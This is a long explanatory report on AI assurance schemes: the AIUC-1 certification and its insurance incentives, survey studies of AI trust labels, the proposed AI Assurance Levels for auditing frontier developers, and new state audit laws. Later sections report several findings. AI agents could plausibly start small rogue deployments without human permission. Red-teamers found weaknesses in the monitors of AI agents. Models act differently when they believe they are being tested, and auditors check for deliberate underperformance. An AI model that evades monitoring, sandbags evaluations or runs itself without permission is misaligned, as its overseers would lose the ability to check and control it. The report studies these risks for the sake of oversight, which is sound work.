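A partnership with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body behind SOC 2, may be the most important step toward wider adoption of AIUC-1. Bramwell (2026) reported the partnership on October 19 in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the new service combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1. AIUC-1 could therefore spread through purchasing rules that already require SOC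 2. Kvist had compared AIUC-1 with SOC 2 at the launch, when the two had no such connection.

The partnership could also make it easier to find enough auditors. Sensiba gained full accreditation for AIUC-1 only on November 4, and the standards company BSI also offers the certification. Accounting firms that already do SOC 2 work could add many more auditors.

It could also bring in SOC 2's weaknesses. The audited company chooses and pays the accounting firm, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors before the reform. A SOC 2 auditor may know a lot about passwords and data storage but little about how to trick an AI agent. AIUC's own tests should help if they stay separate from the accountants' work and customers look at the results.

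### Who loses money if a certified agent fails

AIUC combines several roles that other schemes often divide among organizations. It writes the standard, helps applicants meet it, runs the adversarial tests, issues the certificate, arranges insurance and maintains the list of accredited auditors. Schellman says it only assesses the companies it audits and does not advise them, which separates part of the work. But neither Schellman nor the developer's customers control the adversarial tests.

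Some of the companies that AIUC certifies also help to shape the standard. ElevenLabs contributed to it, and KPMG joined a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders who advise AIUC. These leaders know how agents fail in practice, and many of them buy agents, so they have reasons to want strict rules. But a company that advises on a requirement it must meet has a reason to prefer one that its product already satisfies.

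Labenz, who has invested in AIUC, asked the founders how they would avoid failing as the credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies had an incentive to please the companies that paid them, and many highly rated bonds went bad. Kvist replied that the agencies had no direct financial stake in the accuracy of their ratings, but that AIUC has such a stake because of its insurance.

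The size of that stake depends on who pays the claims. Stan writes that AIUC "underwrites the risk", which can mean either assessing and pricing a risk or promising to pay for it. In late 2025, Dattani described a plan in which insurers would pay the claims. AIUC would act as a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on insurers' behalf. The insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit, so large claims would reduce its income, possibly to nothing.

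A commission on the insurers' profit gives AIUC a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than if it paid the claims itself. Suppose AIUC receives 15% of that profit, charges $100,000 for a certificate, and passes a weak agent that adds $300,000 to expected claims. AIUC loses $45,000 in commission and the insurers lose $255,000. The certificate fee still leaves AIUC $55,000 ahead, before the cost of its own work. With this fee and commission, AIUC would lose money only if the agent added more than about $667,000 in claims. If the developer buys no insurance, AIUC loses no commission.

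Kvist has a better answer to this than the commission. He says that if certified agents produce heavy losses, insurers will stop working with AIUC and it will go out of business. That threat is real, and insurers can see the claims, which ordinary visitors to the websites TRUSTe certified could not. But it works slowly, because a certificate brings in its fee at once while a serious claim may take years to reach an insurer. It also does little for customers whose suppliers have a certificate but no insurance.

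AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warned that relying on a few providers or testing methods could create false confidence. The warning applies to AIUC too, because if its scenarios all miss the same weakness, every agent it certifies may have that weakness.

Customers could judge AIUC more easily if they knew how many applicants fail. The founders gave failure rates for attacks but none for applicants. Few applicants may fail outright, since AIUC finds the gaps first and helps close them before the audit. A low failure rate could mean that most agents improve enough to deserve the certificate, or that almost any developer who keeps paying will get one. Figures for applicants who withdrew, and for certificates lost after a quarterly retest, would help show which is true.

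The detailed test results are also usually private. The developer shares them with prospective customers in a report, while public announcements tend to give the number of tests and a favourable summary. A bank with a security team can ask for the report and compare suppliers, but a small business that sees only the certificate cannot make that comparison. A developer whose agent did exceptionally well gets no extra public credit for it.

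Claims data would provide stronger evidence. If certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses than similar uncertified ones, AIUC's tests probably measure something that matters. If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones led to a claim each year, insurers would need to observe about 1,100 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to allow for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to apply for certification. The public evidence so far consists mainly of test counts and company announcements, so the insurers at Lloyd's are relying largely on AIUC's tests when they accept these risks.

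## The Swiss Digital Trust Label: how buyers respond to AI labels

A company that buys a refund agent can ask to read the AIUC-1 report. People who use a bank's chatbot or an insurance app rarely get that chance, so they have to rely mostly on a label's logo. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation in Geneva, launched the Digital Trust Label for such users in January 2022. Researchers have since tested whether this label and similar fictional ones make people more willing to use AI.

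### What the label certifies

The label covers one digital service at a time, such as an app or a chatbot. Its first holders were Swiss Re, Swisscom, Credit Suisse and two start-ups, according to the Swiss Digital Initiative's *WEF 2022* (2022). At launch it had 35 criteria in four groups: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The third version, *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024), has 43 criteria, including several new ones for AI.

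Most of the criteria cover topics like encryption, passwords, consent and clear information for users. Two directly address robustness testing. One requires providers that use AI to have "specific mechanisms to assess their robustness, resilience, and accuracy". The other requires them to keep looking for security weaknesses, including "model or prompt hacking". Neither sets a minimum number of tests or a pass mark, although auditors also follow separate interpretation guidelines. As the criteria are worded, a developer that tries fifty attacks a year and one that pays for months of red-teaming could both qualify and display the same logo.

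In the audit described in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), third-party auditors check the service against each criterion after a scoping call, and a separate committee reviews their report. The provider must fix any problems before it gets the label, which lasts three years, with two audits in that time. According to *Request for Proposal Audit Services* (Kaliff, 2023), the client pays the auditor directly, and the work takes 8 to 15 "FTEs" (presumably full-time working days) over three to six months.

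The auditor was SGS, a Swiss testing and inspection company. Gädig's *Digital Trust Label* (2021) explained that SGS would only recommend whether to award the label and the foundation would decide, so that the label stayed independent of its auditor. SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025) reports that the foundation handed the label over to SGS in January 2025, which ended that separation. A panel of experts still reviews each audit, according to SGS's *Digital Trust Label Certification*, but SGS now both runs the scheme and earns the audit fees, a conflict of interest similar to AIUC's.

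### Ratings before and after people saw the label

Scharowski and colleagues used the Digital Trust Label in a survey of 302 people, a sample that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the label and asked participants to rate the same AI again with the label.

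| Average rating | Without the label | With the label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

The effect sizes range from 0.27 to 0.51, usually considered small to medium (Hedges' *g*, here the average change divided by the spread of individual changes). Trust rose for both kinds of use, so the gap between them narrowed only from 17.3 to 14.8 points. People still trusted a labelled AI for hiring or diagnosis less than an unlabelled one for music or routes.

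The survey had no control group. Everyone answered the same questions twice and knew that only the label had changed, so some people may have raised their ratings the second time because they thought they were expected to.

The answers also suggest that people gave the label more credit than its contents justified. In the survey, 81% preferred an AI with the label, but only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns. The 12 people interviewed earlier thought the label dealt well with privacy but not with the AI's performance. One wanted a criterion showing that an AI had been right 99% of the time rather than 80%, which would be a result-based mark. Some worried that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust".

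### A randomised comparison, and the effect on unlabelled rivals

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of repeated questions by showing the label to only some participants. They ran three experiments with an invented label for "trustworthy AI" and invented AI systems, such as MyJob, which decides whether to invite an applicant for an interview. Participants rated the systems on seven-point scales.

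The first experiment had 128 participants, mostly living in Germany, recruited through social media and direct messages. The label raised their intention to use MyJob by 1.10 points. In the second, with 232 people recruited in the same way, the same label raised it by 2.21 points and a more detailed version by 2.46. The third tested the detailed label on 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population, and the increase was only 0.64 points, or 0.43 standard deviations. A developer estimating the value of a label should rely mainly on this last figure, because its sample was the largest and most representative.

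The third experiment also tested whether a label on one system lowers ratings of an unlabelled one. Each participant rated two systems, and for one group the first system carried the label. The text beside every unlabelled system said that it had not received a certificate.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its competence, label on first system | 5.06 | 3.92 |
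| Trust in its competence, no labels | 4.27 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use, label on first system | 4.04 | 3.03 |
| Intention to use, no labels | 3.40 | 3.32 |

People who had seen a labelled system were 0.29 points less inclined to use the unlabelled one, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The label therefore made its holder's system more attractive and the rival's less attractive. This strengthens the incentive to get certified, but it can also hurt a developer who tests thoroughly and is still waiting for an auditor. The effect may be weaker in shops, where sellers don't normally point out that a product lacks a certificate.

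The experiment found no sign that the label worked better for high-stakes uses, such as job and university applications, than for recommending music and television series. Scharowski and colleagues had found larger increases for high-stakes uses, so the evidence is mixed.

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the issuing institution.

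### A label can earn trust without any tests behind it

MyJob did not exist, so nobody had tested it. Participants still had a good reason to trust it more, since they read that a panel of experts had checked it against published criteria. They responded strongly to the label even though the text included no number of tests, score or failure rate. The label even raised ratings on a scale that included the statement "MyJob cares about my well-being", which no robustness test could establish.

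The detailed label in the second experiment also named seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group, but gave no evidence of how well MyJob met them. It still raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.55 points more than the simple label did. A certifier could add such a list to its logo at almost no cost.

This is a serious problem if labels are meant to reward testing. Suppose any label brings a developer $300,000 in extra profit. A certificate based on a review of documents costs $50,000, and one based on months of red-teaming costs $400,000. The developer gains $250,000 from the first and loses $100,000 on the second, so even the developer of a very robust system will choose the document review. To compete, the red-teaming certificate would have to bring in at least $350,000 more than the cheaper one. A label that is easy to get can end up attracting worse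 products, as TRUSTe's seal attracted worse websites.

The result from Wischnewski and colleagues offers a partial solution. If people respond only to issuers they trust, a careful certifier can build a reputation that a careless one lacks. But people may trust an issuer because they recognize its name rather than because it tests well, and they will find it harder to learn each issuer's reputation when several labels compete. The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label* cites a study that found more than 50 similar initiatives worldwide. One of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees complained that organic food already had 20 labels and that consumers could hardly tell them apart.

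### What people say they would pay

Two studies by the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer measured how much people would pay for trust. In the first, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 people saw imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with labels for a low, middle or high level of data security and privacy. They then saw two levels side by side and said how much more, as a percentage of the price, they would pay for the product with the higher one.

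The premium grew with the difference between the levels. People offered more when the label was a coloured graphic than when it was text, although they trusted products with text labels more. Pfeuffer gives a Bayes factor of about 6 × 10²⁹ for the effect of the levels on price, so the data fit a model with this effect far better than one without it. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the premium, so a developer can't use it to decide how much more to charge.

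Asking people how much more they would pay also implied that the higher level was worth something. Respondents didn't have to spend any money, so someone who offers 10% more for a safer voice assistant in a survey may still buy the cheapest one in a shop. If 10,000 customers each spend $200 a year, a 10% premium is worth $200,000 a year. If customers actually pay only a quarter of that premium, it is worth $50,000, which would cover the document review in the earlier example but not the red-teaming.

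Scharowski and colleagues and de Almeida and colleagues also measured what people said rather than what they bought. An online shop could measure purchases by showing a label to a random half of its visitors. If 5% of visitors buy the product without the label and 5.5% buy it with the label, the shop would need about 31,000 visitors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which a large retailer could easily get. This test would show only whether the label increases sales. To learn whether customers reward better testing, the shop would have to compare labels from strict and lenient certifiers.

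### One mark or several grades

A label with grades, unlike a simple mark, can reward a developer for doing more than the minimum. Pfeuffer adds that customers can misread a missing mark, since the product may have failed or its developer may never have applied.

The second study, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), tested a red, yellow and green label on 100 people in Germany and Austria. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to green, while short advertising slogans did not change trust. In both studies, people rated products without a label about the same as products with a middle-level label, which gave untested products credit they had not earned.

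This result is a good argument for grades if every product must carry one, but an argument against them if the scheme is voluntary. A developer who expects a red label does better with no label, and one who expects yellow would pay the fee and gain little or nothing. Only developers who expect green have a reason to apply, so the three-level scale works like a simple mark. Crash-test programmes avoid this problem because they can rate a car without its maker's consent. Customers could also solve it by becoming suspicious of unlabelled products, but in de Almeida and colleagues' experiment, trust fell only modestly even when participants were told that the certificate was missing.

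Grades also give a careless certifier more room to mislead. Pfeuffer told participants which seven criteria the colours summarised, but deliberately did not define how well a product had to do to get each colour, and assigned the colours to products at random. Participants still trusted green products more, so a developer could earn the same reward from a green label with a very low threshold as from one with a high threshold.

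Neither Pfeuffer nor de Almeida and colleagues compared a graded label with a simple mark, so their results don't show which is better. Grades seem worth the complexity when tests can reliably distinguish neighbouring levels and developers who would score poorly cannot opt out. If either condition fails, a simple mark with a published minimum and a public test report would probably mislead fewer people.

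### Buyers who can read the report

Professional buyers could behave differently from the people in these surveys. They can read the test report and run their own tests, and many will have to answer for the choice if the system fails. But that responsibility may also lead a purchasing manager to want a certificate mainly as proof of having followed the rules. If the rules accept any certificate, developers have a reason to get the cheapest one.

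The closest evidence comes from Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*. They interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers, engineers and managers who use or build AI, and showed them prototype labels for two image-recognition models. The labels were based on the EU's energy labels and gave colour-coded grades for energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness.

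Most participants liked how quickly they could compare the models, but those with more expertise wanted more detail. The head of an AI start-up preferred to test models personally. Robustness caused more confusion than any other measure. On these labels it meant resistance to small, deliberate changes to a picture, but one participant thought it meant that the model rarely made things up. If people who work with AI can misread the word, a label for the public needs to name the attack or failure the testers looked for.

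Opinions differed on who should issue the labels. Several participants wanted a central, official or independent body, while nearly half worried that an authority could be biased, take bribes or be deceived. Others liked self-certification with open access to the labelling method, because they could then check the results themselves. Such checks are practical for the small image models in the study, which anyone can download, but would not work for a commercial chatbot if the important tests need access to the developer's internal systems.

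The labels shifted people's attention. When participants first described what they needed from AI, they mentioned consistency and robustness only four times and predictive quality 15 times. After they saw the labels, they talked about energy use as often as accuracy. A robustness grade might similarly lead buyers to ask suppliers about testing, which could help careful developers even if the grade is crude.

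In Pfeuffer's second study, participants who knew more about AI distinguished more sharply between the levels, trusting green products more and red ones less. But the colours had no defined thresholds, so even these participants could not tell whether the label they were responding to meant anything.

None of these studies shows that professional buyers reward deeper testing. Fischer and colleagues' participants commented on prototypes and did not have to buy anything, and five of the 16 had worked with at least one of the researchers before. In a better test, researchers would give purchasing managers reports on two similar agents with the same certificate, one based on 300 clean tests and the other on 3,000, and record how much more they would pay for the second. Their answers would be stronger evidence if their companies then had to buy at that price.

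## AI Assurance Levels: grading audits of frontier developers

A purchasing manager who compares test reports on two AI agents built on the same company's model may still not know how that company protects the model from theft or what it does with unreleased versions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits of the developers themselves, graded by AI Assurance Level from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The audits are meant for "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

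The paper has 48 authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Two work for AIUC, one works for UL Solutions, and others come from the testing groups METR and Apollo Research. All four organisations could gain business or influence if audits became standard, so readers should be a little wary of the paper's judgements about which existing assessments deserve a level.

### How a sound audit of one model can mislead

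An audit can be right about the model it examined and still give a false picture of the company. A developer usually runs many models at once, and a preview version for business partners may have weaker safeguards than the flagship that auditors saw. The same model also becomes riskier if the developer loosens a filter or gives it a new tool. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when a program links many of its actions together. Even good safeguards on the public product are useless if a thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and runs the model without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have lost AI research secrets to theft.

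The auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. A large amount of unexplained computing may mean that the company has a model the auditors have not seen. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written release procedure. Robustness testing is only one part of such an audit, which also covers information security and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

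### What auditors do at each level

Common Criteria graded the depth of product evaluations in a similar way, but the higher AALs cover the whole company. The last column gives the authors' view as of January 2026. When they gave dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, they assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | What they do | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
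| AAL-1 (limited assurance) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its outside interface, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, do limited red-teaming and interview key staff | Now |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Parts of the systems' internals, samples of training logs, and records of decisions and incidents | Repeat some of the company's tests, red-team extensively and check that the deployed model is the audited one | Early to mid-2026 |
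| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Monitor the company continuously and review major decisions as it takes them | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the whole infrastructure, and sites open to short-notice inspection | Verify the hardware, use several independent teams and pay whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

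At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. They can find dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but not deliberate concealment or abilities that only sophisticated testing would reveal. In the paper's suitably narrow example of a conclusion, auditors who tested a system for three weeks through the outside interface found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

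AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but they may miss problems in areas they did not sample, and they assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. They might report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one deployment.

At AAL-3, auditors should detect most concealment, including major training runs that the company has not disclosed. For example, they might conclude from computing records that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. A company could still fool the auditors by corrupting the monitoring equipment or conspiring with others.

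AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Auditors would use hardware checks and cryptographic records to confirm, for instance, that a developer had obeyed limits on training a model for dangerous tasks. They could still miss an entirely new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China may one day require audits this strict.

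A customer who worries about carelessness could reasonably rely on an AAL-2 audit, but one who suspects the developer of lying would need at least AAL-3.

### What more assurance costs and buys

The authors estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates loose and very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that released a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

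The extra money might buy a better chance of finding a serious flaw. As an invented example, suppose 20% of developers have such a flaw in their safeguards, and an audit finds it 30% of the time at AAL-1, 60% at AAL-2 and 90% at AAL-3.

| Evidence available to the customer | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| No audit | 20% |
| Clean AAL-1 audit | 15% |
| Clean AAL-2 audit | 9% |
| Clean AAL-3 audit | 2% |

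After a clean AAL-2 audit, the chance of a flaw is about 6 percentage points lower than after a clean AAL-1 audit. If the flaw would cost customers $10 million in total, that difference is worth about $600,000 to them, roughly the extra price of the deeper audit. If it would cost them $100 million, the difference is worth about $6 million, or roughly ten times the extra price. The true detection rates are unknown, and auditors could estimate them only through experiments such as repeating audits or planting flaws.

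For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue. The price would matter much more to a start-up, but for the largest developers it is probably a smaller obstacle than giving outsiders access to their secrets.

### A high level can accompany a bad result

An AAL indicates how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The paper mostly gives favourable examples because developers would normally get a chance to fix problems before publication.

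Someone who sees "AAL-3" in an advertisement could easily read it as a high score, just as they might with "TL-30" on a safe. The two imaginary audits below show why the level should not appear on its own.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Level | AAL-1 | AAL-3 |
| Scope | Cyber misuse of one chatbot | All major risks across the company |
| Finding | No evidence of reliable help with novel attacks | Poor protection of model weights against theft |
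| Left out | Internal models and information security | Nothing important |
| Conditions | Current version, with its filters on | Current security arrangements |

A logo showing only the level would favour Developer B, even though its audit found a serious weakness. A useful public label would therefore also have to give the finding, the scope, the conditions, the date, the auditor's name and who paid. It should also say whether the developer refused the auditor access to anything. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

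Under the proposal, the company's board would receive the full report. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, level and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

### Conclusions that lapse when the system changes

If auditors had started a three-week AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 on the day OpenAI published its report on the model, customers could have relied on the result for five weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out. A four-month AAL-2 audit would have ended about two months after GPT-6 Astra came out.

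Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture, which change slowly, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated tools would continuously monitor the deployed system's behaviour and settings.

Each certificate would also state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or drop to a lower level until auditors had reviewed the change. For example, if a developer gave its chatbot a tool for running programs, a finding about cyber misuse should lapse at once, but a finding about how the company stores its weights could stand.

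It is hard to decide which changes are material. Under AIUC-1, the developer's own staff approve changes between quarterly tests, so they could make decisions that suit the developer. Automatic expiry removes some of that discretion, but suspending certificates after every small update would soon make them worthless to customers. The authors acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review.

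### Who would make developers accept an audit

The paper begins with large buyers. Governments could require an audit at a stated level, by an accredited auditor, before they buy AI for health care or defence. They could also decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI harms from ordinary policies. A business that knows its policy does not cover AI failures has a financial reason to choose an audited model.

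Buyers would also need some assurance about the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation in tiers, with separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity. They also want an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The overseer would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. They warn against rewarding a shallow audit with broad protection from liability, because that would weaken developers' reasons to prevent harm.

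These incentives would miss some companies. Safe Superintelligence Inc., for example, does not prioritise selling to outside customers, so buyers have little influence over it. A legal duty can cover companies that buyers cannot influence. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. An outside auditor must check each developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to frontier companies with more than $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

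The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is about the price of an AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone would barely deter a company that wanted to avoid a deep audit. Bad publicity or a lost government contract could cost the company far more.

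### What auditors did in 2026

Brundage now leads AVERI, a non-profit institute launched in January to promote frontier audits. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as an action-oriented think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AIUC also donated.

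METR has done much of the practical work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, although it came out before their paper and three of them work at METR.

Later reviews show that an outside assessor can publish unwelcome findings. In March, METR (2026) examined an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's case about the risks of automating AI research. It did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey the company relied on. The relationship continued after this criticism, and METR published two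 more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November.

METR also tested defences from the inside. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with someone from Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses.

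METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to the proposed company-wide audit. It was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

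METR's summary does not assign the pilot an AAL. The pilot's one-month assessment window resembles AAL-1, but its focus on whole companies is closer to AAL-2. The paper describes its levels as preliminary sketches, and a working scheme would need a rule for mixed cases like this. The safest rule would grade an audit by its weakest part, because otherwise a developer could advertise a broad but shallow audit as a deep one.

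The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Customers therefore can't use the report to choose the most careful of the four, and that company gets no commercial reward from it.

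Paying the auditor differently, as in the Gujarat trial, would not solve this problem. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it depends on the companies for access, and it says the need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and some of its judgements. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It ran a second exercise from August to October 2026.

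The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, describes a narrower role for outsiders in its report on how members use third-party assessments. Outsiders may check a developer's tests, apply their own methods or supply missing expertise. The report does not cover broader auditing, and under the arrangements it describes, developers decide when to call in assessors and how deeply they assess. A company can learn a lot from such assessments, but they give customers little assurance because the company chose the scope.

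Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about the same access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues also mention embedded auditors as one way to monitor a company continuously. Such auditors already work in large banks and American nuclear plants.

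### Could a company pass by following weak rules?

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become box-ticking, because companies tend to work towards whatever the auditor measures. They would keep the goals of an audit fixed but let auditors change their methods as AI changes. This makes tests harder to rehearse, but a company's own rules may still be too weak.

Existing laws mostly require developers to have safety policies and set few standards for what those policies must achieve. An AAL-2 audit might confirm that a developer followed its release procedure perfectly, even if the procedure would allow the release of almost any model. Common Criteria had the same problem, because vendors could earn a high level for a modest claim. The paper recommends that auditors also judge companies against good industry practice, but acknowledges that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria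 exist.

METR's May review gives some reason for optimism because METR examined whether Anthropic's argument was convincing, not just whether Anthropic had written one. Findings must also have consequences. Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Auditors could partly address this objection by listing the fixes they requested and recording at the next audit which ones the developer made.

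### When the model behaves differently for its auditors

Evaluation awareness weakens any audit that depends on test results. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit Transluce found in August 2026 that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who they believe they are talking to, though the effects were small on average. The problem is worst at AAL-1, where auditors have little besides tests and interviews. AAL-2 auditors can look inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance and compare the tests with internal records. These checks make a clean result more believable but not certain.

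### Too few people to do the audits

Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small, and audits at the higher levels would need many more of them. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year and salaries account for the whole price, a $1 million AAL-2 audit takes five specialists a year, or fifteen specialists four months. Auditing ten developers once a year at this level would require 50 full-time specialists. At $5 million each, AAL-3 audits of the same ten companies would require 250.

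Money may be easier to find than staff. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would cover about 70 audits at $1 million each, though it has many other projects to pay for. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and other academics as auditors, since they already have many of the technical skills. The legal protection they propose could also help. Without it, a small audit firm might refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear that a developer would sue over an honest report that hurt the developer's share price. Better tools would reduce the work. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the capacity to check AI is falling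 behind its capabilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Taylor runs an AI company, but Brundage and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the cost of audits.

Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare. If too few qualified teams exist by then, developers will have to wait or hire less experienced ones, and the state may get the shallow audits the proposal was meant to prevent. A sensible first step would be to require AAL-1 from every covered developer and reserve the scarce specialists for AAL-2 audits of the few most advanced companies.

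## Connecticut's verification pilot: legal rewards for verified AI

Connecticut is trying a voluntary approach, whereas Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028. From October 1, 2027, Connecticut can approve up to five private organisations to verify AI models. If someone sues over an injury that a verified model caused, the developer may be able to use the verification as evidence.

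The pilot is a modest version of regulatory markets, in which the government decides what companies must achieve and licensed private bodies make sure they do.

### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argued that governments lack the money and technical staff to keep up with AI, while self-regulation leaves companies without formal public oversight. Both had ties to OpenAI, a company that regulatory markets would regulate.

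In their alternative, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later.

The paper illustrates this with commercial drones. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool a drone's image-recognition model. In a well-known example from research, one such change made a model label a panda as a gibbon with near certainty. The prototype for drones would work as follows:

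1. A government agency sets the outcome, for example how often attacks on drones may succeed. The agency could be national or local.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show the agency that their methods achieve the outcome. One city could accept a licence that another had issued.
3. The law requires companies that make, program or use the drones to buy services from a licensed regulator.
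4. The regulator tests each model before the company deploys it. It can keep some types of attack secret, so that a client can't prepare for them. It can also teach clients how to train more robust models.
5. The agency audits the regulators, collects data on their clients' drones and may run its own attacks. It can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.
6. The agency protects competition, for example by capping each regulator's market share. It can also make a regulator hand over a client's test sets and results when the client switches.

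Suppose the agency allows one successful attack per 100,000 flights, and three regulators offer their services.

| Regulator | Annual fee | Successful attacks per 100,000 flights | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 0.2 | Keeps its licence but loses clients to B |
| B | $30,000 | 0.9 | Keeps its licence and gains clients |
| C | $10,000 | 3 | Loses its licence |

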